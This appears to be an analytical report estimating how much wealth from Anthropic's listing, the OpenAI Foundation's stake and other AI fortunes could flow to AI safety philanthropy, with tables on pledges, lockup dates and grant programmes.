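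### Employee pledges and the equity match

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its equity match. For employees who joined early, Anthropic gives three shares for each share they pledge to charity, on up to half of their stock. For those who joined later, it gives one share for each share they pledge, on up to a quarter of their stock.

If an early employee with $10 million of stock pledges the maximum, she gives $5 million and Anthropic adds $15 million, so charity gets $20 million. A later employee with the same $10 million can pledge $2.5 million, which Anthropic doubles to $5 million.

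TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion of its own. At the $95 share price it used, that is 242 million pledged shares and 558 million matching shares. At $87.64 a share, the pledged shares are worth $21 billion and the matching shares $49 billion.

These figures suggest that early employees pledged most of the stock. Anthropic's match comes to 2.3 times what employees promised. A mix of 3-to-1 matches for early employees and 1-to-1 matches for others would average that much if about 65% of the pledged stock qualified for the higher rate. If current staff had made all the pledges, the average participant would have promised about $8 million of their own stock. The typical amount is probably much lower, because early employees tend to hold far more stock than recent hires.

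Pollard reports that Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock, which carries no votes. This should matter little to charities, because the shares have the same economic rights as ordinary ones and generally convert into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party.

Shareholders pay for the match, as they do for the Public Benefit Fund. The two total 1.4 billion shares, or 47% of the charitable pool, so nearly half of the giving that people credit to Anthropic's founders and staff is corporate.

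The match helps explain why AI safety groups and other charities are so interested in a few thousand employees. It also makes the employees' decisions matter more than their own wealth would suggest, because charity receives four fewer shares for each share an early employee decides not to pledge.

### The co-founders' pledge

Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the seven co-founders together own about 1.69 billion shares. Eighty percent of that is 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price and $118 billion at $87.64 a share. The pledge is therefore the largest of the three channels. Sataua valued it at $79 billion in late October, using the price of about $59 a share from the latest private funding round. The rise in the share price alone increased the pledge's value by 41% between her article and the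 listing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the pledge in a January essay about AI's risks. He argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". News reports, including ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), often describe the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes it more narrowly as 80% of "their personal equity in Anthropic".

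In the same registration statement, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and says they are not legally binding, so they give no charity a right to the money. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They could give to charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else. Companies can face legal claims over false statements in a registration statement, so the document is good evidence that all seven founders made the pledge.

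Anthropic's founders may give sooner than earlier technology billionaires did, because they can donate stock without giving up control of their company. Founders often hold on to stock to keep that control. Anthropic's founders vote through a jointly owned LLC, which has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters however much stock its members own. Sataua reports that each founder can stay in the LLC by keeping just 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. They could therefore donate the pledged 80%, and most of the remaining 20%, without losing their votes in the LLC. But people also keep stock because they expect its price to rise, and the voting arrangement doesn't change that incentive.

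### What it adds up to

The table values everything at the listing price and at the close on 23 November. The last column uses the fully diluted share count on 30 June, about 16.9 billion. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Channel | Shares | At $83 | At $87.64 | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847m | $70bn | $74bn | 5.0% |
| Employee pledges | 242m | $20bn | $21bn | 1.4% |
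| Anthropic's match | 558m | $46bn | $49bn | 3.3% |
| Co-founders' pledge | 1,352m | $112bn | $118bn | 8.0% |
| Total | 2,999m | $249bn | $263bn | 17.7% |

After the listing, TechCrunch put Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion. That figure is lower because it leaves out the co-founders. It uses the $95 share price; at $87.64, it would be $144 billion.

When Anthropic announced the fund, it said roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", including the founders' pledge and the employee match. The parts in the table add up to slightly less than 18%. The difference is about 390 million shares, worth $34 billion on 23 November.

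Anthropic may have rounded up, or it may have used a smaller share count. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering, excluding unexercised options and other stock not yet issued. The same 3 billion charitable shares are 22% of that. TechCrunch's estimate of employee pledges could also be too low. The company's own documents give the size of the fund and of the founders' holdings, so any real shortfall is probably in the figure for employee pledges and the match. These would have to be about 50% larger than TechCrunch estimated to bring the total to a full 20% of the June count. A mixture of rounding and underestimation seems most likely. In any case, the uncertainty is small compared with the movement in the share price, which fell by more than a fifth from its opening trade in three days.

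It matters more how binding each arrangement is. In the terms used for the gap, the co-founders' $118 billion is only pledged. The fund's $74 billion is committed, because Anthropic has moved the shares into an entity whose purpose is to give them away. But this commitment is weaker than a gift to a charity, because Anthropic owns the entity. How much weaker depends on governance rules that the company has not yet fully set out.

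Some of the employees' $70 billion is committed and some is only pledged, but the split is unclear. Stock that an employee has already moved into a donor-advised fund is committed, as are the matching shares that followed it. Stock that she has only promised to give is pledged, and the match on it depends on her keeping that promise.

If every holder had already committed it, the whole $263 billion would produce about $5.3 billion a year for AI safety at the illustrative rates used earlier (a 10% payout and a 20% safety share). That is slightly less than the $6 billion that foundations give to climate. The Public Benefit Fund alone would produce $1.5 billion.

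### When holders can sell or give

Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days from the 18 November prospectus, lasting until mid-May 2027 at the latest. It could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The co-founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days but could end early, after the third-quarter results, and some of their shares may be released around the 180-day mark.

Anthropic is releasing the stock in stages. The table combines the dates MarketWatch took from the prospectus with the final limits Canelakes reports.

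| Date | Stock that comes out of lockup |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315m shares of current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303m shares |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303m shares |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353m shares |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353m shares |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | About 1.7bn shares |
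| Mid-May 2027 at the latest | The remainder for most holders, and possibly some founders' shares |
| 18 November 2027 at the latest | The founders' remaining shares |

The releases between December and February include Class N stock, which belongs mainly to Anthropic's business partners, so not all of those shares go to potential donors. The November release went mostly to people who have worked for the company. At 315 million shares, it was larger than the 242 million that employees have pledged, so in principle some staff could have begun giving as soon as trading started. But the release covered people who have pledged nothing as well as those who have pledged a lot.

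These dates mean the listing will add very little to AI safety giving in 2026. Employees can't move most of their stock into donor-advised funds until the first half of 2027, and their grants will come after that. The founders can't give most of theirs until late 2027 unless their lockup ends early. 2028 is the first full calendar year in which all three channels could pay out freely. The Public Benefit Fund might start sooner, but Anthropic hasn't said when.

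The releases could also lower the stock's value before donors can give it. Michael Kramer, the investor who wrote the MarketWatch article, argues that the added supply may push the price down. Lockup agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those Anthropic has yet to issue, compared with the 1.127 billion it sold in the offering. But the release dates are public, so traders who expect the price to fall can sell beforehand, and some of the effect may already be in the price.

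Sales by charities could also push the price down. Their 3 billion shares are 2.7 times as many as Anthropic sold in the offering. If donors gave them all within a year or two and the recipients sold them quickly, they would probably get less than the price in the table. Selling gradually would avoid some of that loss but keep the money in a volatile stock for longer.

### What Anthropic has already given

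Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that, before the listing, Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense related to its charitable giving. "Non-cash" here means the expense was for stock. Under US accounting rules, a company records a gift as an expense when it makes the gift or when its promise becomes unconditional. The expense therefore suggests that some of Anthropic's stock has already been given or unconditionally promised, though that stock may still be in donor-advised funds.

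The company has also announced three programmes in dollars, which come to $400 million, or about 0.15% of the value of the stock.

- The largest is the $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market.
- In June, Anthropic pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help them use AI. Anthropic pays the fellows. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude. At 400 hosts, the cash grants come to $4 million, so most of the budget presumably goes on the fellows themselves.
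- In November, Anthropic promised nonprofits in the Bay Area $50 million through 2027, by way of a donor-advised fund that the San Francisco Foundation runs. Canelakes reports that a food bank, a winter shelter, the social services charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme shared the first $500,000. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the gift did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

None of the $400 million counts towards closing the gap, because it is a company's own spending and funds work on jobs, nonprofits' use of AI, and local services. The $40 million that Anthropic gave this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, does not count either, because it is political spending.

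## What the OpenAI Foundation can spend and what it funds

A single nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds most of OpenAI's charitable stock, while Anthropic's is held by thousands of people and a company-owned fund. How much of OpenAI's reaches AI safety depends on how quickly the foundation's board spends and what it counts as "AI resilience". The foundation has approved about $1 billion in grants so far, and AI safety appears to be a small part of that.

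### The recapitalization

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, whose investors could earn profits only up to a cap. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit. That claim was very hard to value because it would pay out only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the claim with ordinary shares. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the for-profit business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The stake was worth $130 billion at the time. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

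Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that the deal that gave the Foundation its stake left the nonprofit's board in charge of the company while making it easier for investors to profit. The Foundation holds that control through a special right to appoint the company's directors. Its 26% stake determines how much of OpenAI's financial success belongs to charity.

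### What the stake is worth

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to a tax filing reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). But if the rights are the warrant from the recapitalization, they can't pay for grants before about 2040, so $140 billion is the better measure of what the Foundation could have spent.

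Ransohoff's more recent figure, from May 2026, is $220 billion. Ransohoff left out the warrant and assumed that the Foundation still owned 26% of OpenAI, but that percentage falls when OpenAI issues new shares to investors. If new investors had received a tenth of the company since the recapitalization, for example, the Foundation would own 23.4%, worth $199 billion.

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so the value of the Foundation's stake is based on the price private investors last agreed to pay. The company's recent results are a reason for caution about that price. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

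### Turning shares into cash

Very little of this wealth is available as cash (Dobler 2026, *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation*). To sell shares, the Foundation has to find private buyers, usually in a funding round or a sale that OpenAI organises, whereas Anthropic's donors will be able to sell on a stock exchange once their lockups end. The Foundation could also borrow against its shares or receive cash from OpenAI.

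The Foundation should be able to raise $1 billion a year by selling shares, because that is about 0.1% of OpenAI at the May valuation. To raise $11 billion, or 5% of its stake, it would have to find buyers for 1.3% of the company every year. Employees and early investors also want to sell, and OpenAI needs to raise money from many of the same buyers. A stock market listing would make large sales easier, though a lockup would probably delay the Foundation's sales.

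Selling shares also reduces the Foundation's share of any later growth. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, its stake would fall from 26% to about 16% in ten years, even if OpenAI issued no new stock. It could keep its right to appoint directors, but its control would then depend more on legal agreements and less on ownership.

A board that expects OpenAI to keep growing therefore has a financial reason to wait. If the shares rose by 20% a year, $1 billion of stock would be worth about $2.5 billion after five years. But waiting makes less sense for AI safety than for most causes, because research on how to control advanced AI is much less useful if it arrives after companies have built the systems it was meant to make safe.

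### What the law requires

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, accepted the recapitalization on several conditions. The Foundation must keep the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. When deciding safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board. These conditions don't govern how fast the Foundation gives.

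Tax law doesn't set a pace either while the Foundation remains a public charity, because the 5% minimum payout applies only to private foundations.

Berger suspected in the Asterisk discussion that the OpenAI Foundation will eventually become a private foundation, and there is good reason to agree. Public charities usually have to show support from a broad range of people or public bodies, and Beaty reports that OpenAI's nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024. However, the test covers several years and doesn't count gains from selling shares as income, so the Foundation may pass it for some time.

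If it became a private foundation, a 5% payout would be $7 billion a year based on the equity in the tax filing, or $11 billion at the May valuation. Either would be far more than $1 billion. But the payout rule excludes assets that a foundation uses directly for its charitable purpose, and the Foundation could argue that its OpenAI shares qualify because controlling the company is part of its mission. It might need a similar argument to keep the shares, since a private foundation and its insiders together generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

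The Foundation could also meet a spending target without funding any working charity. Reich pointed out in the same discussion that it could legally put $1 billion into a donor-advised fund. Berger thought the Foundation would probably say it wasn't allowed to do that.

### From promises to grants

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away very little for years. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the for-profit business took over most of the work. The nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024.

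An advisory commission that OpenAI convened in 2025 recommended that it put far more money into the nonprofit, and that July OpenAI promised $50 million in grants. The Foundation granted about $41 million that year, nearly all of it in December.

At the recapitalization, the Foundation made a much larger commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would grant the money, and the Foundation has still set no deadline. At $1 billion a year, granting the full amount would take 25 years.

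In March 2026 the Foundation set its first annual target. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to "invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The target includes some of the $25 billion, so the two figures should not be added together.

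凤凰网 reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December and had paid out several hundred million dollars. It has therefore reached its target early if approvals count, but probably not if only payments do. It had to build a staff at the same time. In March it was still looking for an executive director and had only just appointed the heads of its two main programmes.

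The table shows what the Foundation has announced since December 2025.

| Programme | What it has announced | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | Alzheimer's disease, $100m; public health data, over $125m | Over $225m |
| Jobs and the economy | A commitment to a new grant programme | $250m |
| AI resilience | Grants it was finalising in June | Over $130m |
| Community grants | Two rounds of the People-First AI Fund, $50m each | $100m |
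| City services | A joint programme with the Rockefeller Foundation | Up to $50m |
| Total | | About $705m to $755m |

**Life sciences.** The Alzheimer's grants pay for work such as mapping how the disease develops and finding early signs of it. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the second set of grants, which fund datasets that companies and universities have little reason to create or share. One grantee will try to obtain and publish the records of failed drug programmes, including drug companies' correspondence with US regulators. Another will measure how patients' immune systems respond to targets on cancer cells, to help researchers design personalised vaccines. These projects use AI but aren't intended to make it safer.

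**Jobs and the economy.** The Deep View's *OpenAI prepares for AI's economic shock* describes three aims for the $250 million: measuring AI's economic effects, helping workers through the transition, and finding ways to share the gains. The third aim includes research on taxes and dividends that would change as AI's effects became visible. The Foundation announced the money in May and expected to name the first projects later in the year, so much of it may not have been granted yet.

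The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund allocated $40.5 million of its first $50 million to 208 community organisations, then $9.5 million to groups working mainly on health and local news, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Nearly 3,000 organisations had applied. The second round went to 163 nonprofits, including a legal aid service in Bakersfield, a jazz workshop in Nashville and a newsroom in Honolulu, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

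**City services.** The Rockefeller Foundation announced the joint $50 million programme in October. The programme invites cities around the world to propose uses of AI in public services. The table gives $50 million as an upper limit because some of the money presumably comes from Rockefeller.

About $40 million of the total dates from before the March target. The rest is between $665 million and $715 million, so about $300 million of the approved $1 billion has no announced purpose. If the Foundation has not yet approved any grants from the jobs programme, the unexplained amount is more than $500 million. This is several times the known AI resilience funding, so the Foundation's support for AI safety could be much larger than it has announced.

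### What AI resilience covers

Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, takes the idea from the history of fire and electricity. People made electricity safe with insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and building codes. Zaremba argues in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI needs similar protections. OpenAI's early staff thought that making AI beneficial depended mainly on alignment, getting AI systems to do what people intend. Zaremba still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle".

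The programme started with four areas:

- Bio-resilience aims to prevent engineered pandemics, and to detect and respond to outbreaks.
- Cyber-resilience aims to protect important organisations that can't afford strong defences against AI-assisted attacks.
- AI model safety covers alignment research, independent testing and ways to check that companies deploy models safely.
- Research on young people looks at how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

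The boundaries of the AI Resilience programme have moved several times. Taylor's March list did not include cybersecurity. Zaremba wrote in a June essay that AI's economic effects belong to the wider resilience agenda but that the Foundation handles them in a separate programme. Yet the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* job advert includes the future of the economy in the AI Resilience team's work.

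Other people use the term even more loosely. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, heard from more than 50 experts, who could not agree on a definition. Some meant recovering data after an AI agent deletes it, and others meant proving to regulators that a company has its AI under control. The $25 billion covers both resilience and life sciences, according to the OpenAI Foundation's home page, although Woollaston attributes all of it to resilience. The Foundation has not said how it will divide the money.

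### How much of it is AI safety

On a narrow reading, only the model safety grants count as AI safety funding, because they pay for the kind of work that AI safety funders have traditionally supported. The Foundation hasn't said how it divides the resilience money among the four areas. An equal split of the $130 million would give model safety about $33 million.

Broadly defined, AI safety also includes biosecurity and cybersecurity, because advanced AI could help people create a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure. If each area received an equal share, the total would be about $98 million. Research on young people is harder to include, since most of it concerns learning and wellbeing rather than catastrophic or large-scale harm.

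| What counts as AI safety | Estimated sum |
|---|---|
| Model safety only | $33m |
| Model safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity | $98m |
| All AI resilience grants | $130m |
| All AI resilience grants and the jobs programme | $380m |

The $17.2 million grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, best shows the difficulty. SecureBio reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs to find dangerous pathogens, including engineered ones that would not match any list of known threats. The money should help it get usable results three days after taking a sample instead of fourteen, and will also pay for swabs in three more cities.

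This work would limit the damage if someone used AI to design a pathogen, but it would be just as useful against a natural outbreak and does nothing to make AI models safer. Leaving it out of the AI safety total also matches how other funders classify such work. Coefficient Giving has supported SecureBio's detection work too, but its $351 million for AI safety in 2025 doesn't include biosecurity. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's grant but not Coefficient's would overstate the Foundation's commitment to AI safety.

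Whether to count the jobs programme matters even more, because its $250 million is nearly twice the known resilience funding. Mass unemployment could be a large-scale harm from advanced AI, but most of the programme's work is closer to labour economics and social policy than to what AI safety groups do. Counting it would also mean revisiting the climate comparison, because many other foundations fund work on jobs and the economy that nobody counts as AI safety.

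The narrow figure, perhaps with some of the cybersecurity money added, is the most comparable to the other AI safety totals. That suggests AI safety funding of $30 million to $70 million so far. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is probably too high for AI safety alone, but it is plausible for the whole resilience programme if the Foundation has approved much more than it has announced.

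Model safety accounts for $33 million, or about 5%, of the money announced since March, and the whole resilience programme for almost 20%. These shares are only a rough guide to future spending because they come from the programme's first few months. The $25 billion commitment would not close the gap alone. Even if half of it went to AI resilience over ten years and every dollar counted as AI safety, that would be $1.25 billion a year, about a fifth of what foundations give to climate.

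The Foundation's AI Resources team, under Lennart Heim, also plans to provide grantees with computing power and access to AI models. This support could be very valuable to safety researchers, who often can't afford to run large experiments. But its dollar value is hard to measure because it depends on the price assigned to it, and grantees can't use it to hire people.

AI safety funding from OpenAI itself, rather than the Foundation, doesn't count as philanthropy here. This excludes the $7.5 million grant for independent alignment research that the company announced.

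### Doubts about independence

The Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares, and its board has nearly the same members as the company's. Zaremba came to the Foundation from OpenAI, as did Anna Makanju, who leads its work with nonprofits. A grantee's research could reduce the value of the Foundation's assets if it led to a delayed product or a stricter law. Critics therefore doubt that the Foundation will fund work that threatens the company's interests.

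The Foundation's public choices so far give its critics some support. Most of what it has announced is health research, community grants and studies of the job market, which carry little risk for OpenAI. The Deep View called the jobs programme "good PR" and pointed out that OpenAI would sell less in a weak economy. The grants can still help the public as well as OpenAI.

The word "resilience" has also attracted criticism. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, thought it implied that AI's advance is inevitable and that society can only withstand it. Zaremba told him, "There is no way to align fire." A programme built on that view might neglect proposals to slow AI development or restrict what companies can build. However, in his essay Zaremba calls for independent bodies to evaluate models and public systems to verify that companies deploy them safely, both of which could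 constrain OpenAI.

SecureBio has particular reason to worry about its independence because its AI team tests models for OpenAI and other companies. It says the grant can pay only for pathogen detection and places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may research or publish. The AI team has its own leaders and budget. According to SecureBio, the Foundation fully agreed that the grant should not influence the team's evaluations. In April, while the Foundation was still considering the grant, the team published an assessment criticising the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

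These are strong protections for one grant, and the April assessment is better evidence than any written policy. But a group that only tests models could not separate the funded work from its testing of OpenAI's models, as SecureBio could. Such a group might soften its findings in the hope of another grant, even if nobody asked it to.

Computing power creates a similar problem. The AI Resources team is hiring someone to manage its partnership with OpenAI and secure access to the company's models. If grantees relied on that access, OpenAI would have influence over researchers who are supposed to scrutinise it, and some of the Foundation's spending could return to the company as revenue. The team also plans to work with other suppliers, which would reduce both risks. Recipients of the Foundation's community grants can similarly choose any company's AI tools or none.

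Some critics think grants are the wrong thing to focus on. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity matters as much as whether the money does. The Foundation's power to appoint directors and stop a release could affect AI safety far more than $33 million of grants. However, a comparison of philanthropic dollars leaves out that influence. OpenAI could also point to the grants when critics ask it to accept costlier safeguards.

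## Other fortunes made from AI

AI has also enriched people outside Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation. Those who already fund AI safety, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn, have fortunes of roughly $10 billion to $20 billion. Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Google's two founders were together worth more than $1.1 trillion in late 2025, but little of their known giving goes to AI safety.

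The existing donors also depend on Anthropic more than they seem to. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. All four now finance AI safety grants. If Anthropic's shares fell sharply, some of these donors would probably have less to give, and so would the company's staff.

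### Moskovitz and Tuna

Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion across all causes since 2014. Most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, so the couple supplied roughly four fifths.

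The jump in its AI safety commitments, from $351 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, surprised Coefficient Giving. In the March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because his staff might spend their time starting new organisations instead of expanding old ones. Since then, Coefficient has approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient was this unsure of its own budget for the year despite a decade of experience, so forecasts for people who have never given on this scale should have wide margins of error.

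Moskovitz can't keep up this growth for long. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March by Transformer, a news site that Coefficient funds, implied that he was worth about $10 billion. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion this year. If the couple again supply four fifths of that, they will give $1.6 billion, or 16% of the fortune. This is one of the fastest rates of giving by any living billionaire. The $10 billion may not include money already in Good Ventures. But giving AI safety $6 billion a year, as much as foundations give to climate, would use up $10 billion in less than two years.

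Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake is worth billions of dollars, but a spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell how fast it will spend the money or on what. It could fund lobbying, since some kinds of US nonprofit can spend heavily on that. AI safety is a likely use of the money, because Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. If the stake were worth $5 billion and the nonprofit paid out 10% a year, it would add $500 million a year to the couple's giving, about half of Coefficient's current AI safety budget.

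### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is now much richer than Moskovitz and gives far less. At Anthropic's listing price, his assets were worth €15.5 billion (about $18 billion), most of it in Anthropic stock, according to Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026). In September, Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal* put his wealth at more than €10 billion, and the newspaper's rich-list journalists thought it could reach €25 billion to €30 billion next year if Anthropic's value approached $2 trillion.

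Most of Tallinn's known grants go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of evaluators scores applications and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator. The fund expected its 2025 round to distribute $34.9 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Nearly $10 million of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipients raise money from other donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, had to raise matching funds to receive $1.4 million of its $1.6 million.

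About 86% of the round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted the 89 recipients based on their websites. That makes roughly $30 million for AI safety, or 0.2% of Tallinn's present fortune. He gave more in 2024, when he was less wealthy. His donations funded $51 million of grants that year, the last of a five-year pledge that he had tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether.

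The fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, and Manifund lists it at the midpoint, $30 million. But about 30% of that budget was for the new themes of climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so the AI safety part may be closer to $20 million. It could still turn out higher, because the fund originally planned to distribute only $10 million to $20 million in its 2025 round. Tallinn is also one of the first backers of Lightcone Commons, which expects to grant $20 million this year.

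His low rate of giving probably reflects a shortage of cash more than a lack of commitment. He couldn't easily sell Anthropic stock before the listing, and most holders' lockups last until the spring. If he then gave at Moskovitz's rate of 16% a year and kept the same share for AI, he would grant about $2.5 billion a year to AI safety. No other donor with a record in the field could add as much. He also wants to fund work that employees of AI companies might avoid, such as speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

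### Macroscopic, Schmidt and donors who use advisers

Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026. It funds work on preventing AI misuse, on cooperation between AI systems and on their welfare. It also supports animal welfare and other causes, so some of the $100 million may go to them. Macroscopic bought a stake in Anthropic in 2021. If it kept that stake, the rise in Anthropic's value would explain how it can afford to more than triple its giving in a year.

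Eric Schmidt's fortune comes mainly from Google. Schmidt Sciences, which he funds with his wife Wendy, made 27 AI safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, and Manifund expects about $20 million this year. Most of Schmidt Sciences' other AI funding goes to beneficial uses and to speeding up AI progress. The couple have also funded climate and clean energy work for years through a separate family foundation, so growth in their giving wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap.

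Other rich donors may already be giving through Longview Philanthropy. Manifund's list has $200 million for Longview in 2026, down from $350 million in an earlier version. The compiler had noticed that the running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in half a year, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. If the website counts only AI grants, $200 million is probably too low for all of 2026. The list doesn't show whose money this is, so it could include gifts from people with AI fortunes who have no public record of supporting AI safety.

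### OpenAI's staff and founders

OpenAI's employees may be the richest group of new donors after Anthropic's. Current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, when the company was worth $500 billion. OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, days after Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*.

Neither the share of OpenAI that its employees own nor the amount they have set aside for charity is public. A tenth of the company was worth $85 billion at the May valuation. Suppose employees own that much and put 10% of their stock into charitable accounts, which then pay out 10% a year. If a fifth of the grants went to AI safety, the field would get $170 million a year. That would be more than Macroscopic plans to give to all causes this year, but less than 3% of what foundations give to climate causes.

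A fifth may be too high. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Conference attendance is a crude measure, and people can care about AI safety without being interested in effective altruism. Safety researchers who left OpenAI with shares are perhaps the most likely donors.

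Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, but he had told the US Senate a year earlier that he owned no equity in OpenAI. In 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigns for lighter AI regulation. This political spending isn't philanthropy, but it suggests that AI safety policy groups shouldn't expect much money from him.

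### Musk, Huang and Google's founders

Musk has funded AI safety before. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, a huge sum for the field then, and he was one of the main early donors to OpenAI's nonprofit. His foundation held about $14 billion at the end of 2024 and gave away $474 million that year, mostly to a closely connected Texas nonprofit that runs a school. Musk now owns a large part of an AI developer, xAI, through SpaceX, but his fortune still comes mainly from rockets and cars.

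Huang owes his wealth to AI more directly, because AI companies buy most of Nvidia's chips. He and his wife Lori have mainly supported education. In early 2025 they gave $22.5 million to the California College of the Arts. Their foundation has put a lot of money into a donor-advised fund, whose final recipients are hard to trace. Huang has criticised warnings of AI catastrophe as harmful, so he seems unlikely to fund people who issue them.

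Sergey Brin gave away about $700 million of stock in Google's parent company in May 2025. Most of it went to Catalyst4, a nonprofit he founded to work on brain diseases and climate change. Larry Page's foundation has long made most of its grants to donor-advised funds, so little is known about the causes he supports.

None of these four appears as a backer on Manifund's list. They could be giving anonymously, but donations of several hundred million dollars a year would be hard to hide in a field that received about $570 million in 2025.

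David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy and need time to choose causes. This may explain why new AI millionaires are slow to give, but it is a poor explanation for Huang, Brin and Page, whose companies went public more than 20 years ago.

### Investors in AI companies

Sound Ventures, the investment firm of talent manager Guy Oseary and actor Ashton Kutcher, reportedly owns 0.5% of Anthropic. InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026) valued the stake at about $8.75 billion after the first day of trading. At the 23 November price, it would be worth $7.9 billion. Much of this belongs to investors in the firm's funds, since managers typically keep about a fifth of the profits. Kutcher still became a billionaire, according to Euronews' *Actor Ashton Kutcher enters billionaires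 club as Anthropic floats* (2026). Neither he nor Oseary has a known record of funding AI safety.

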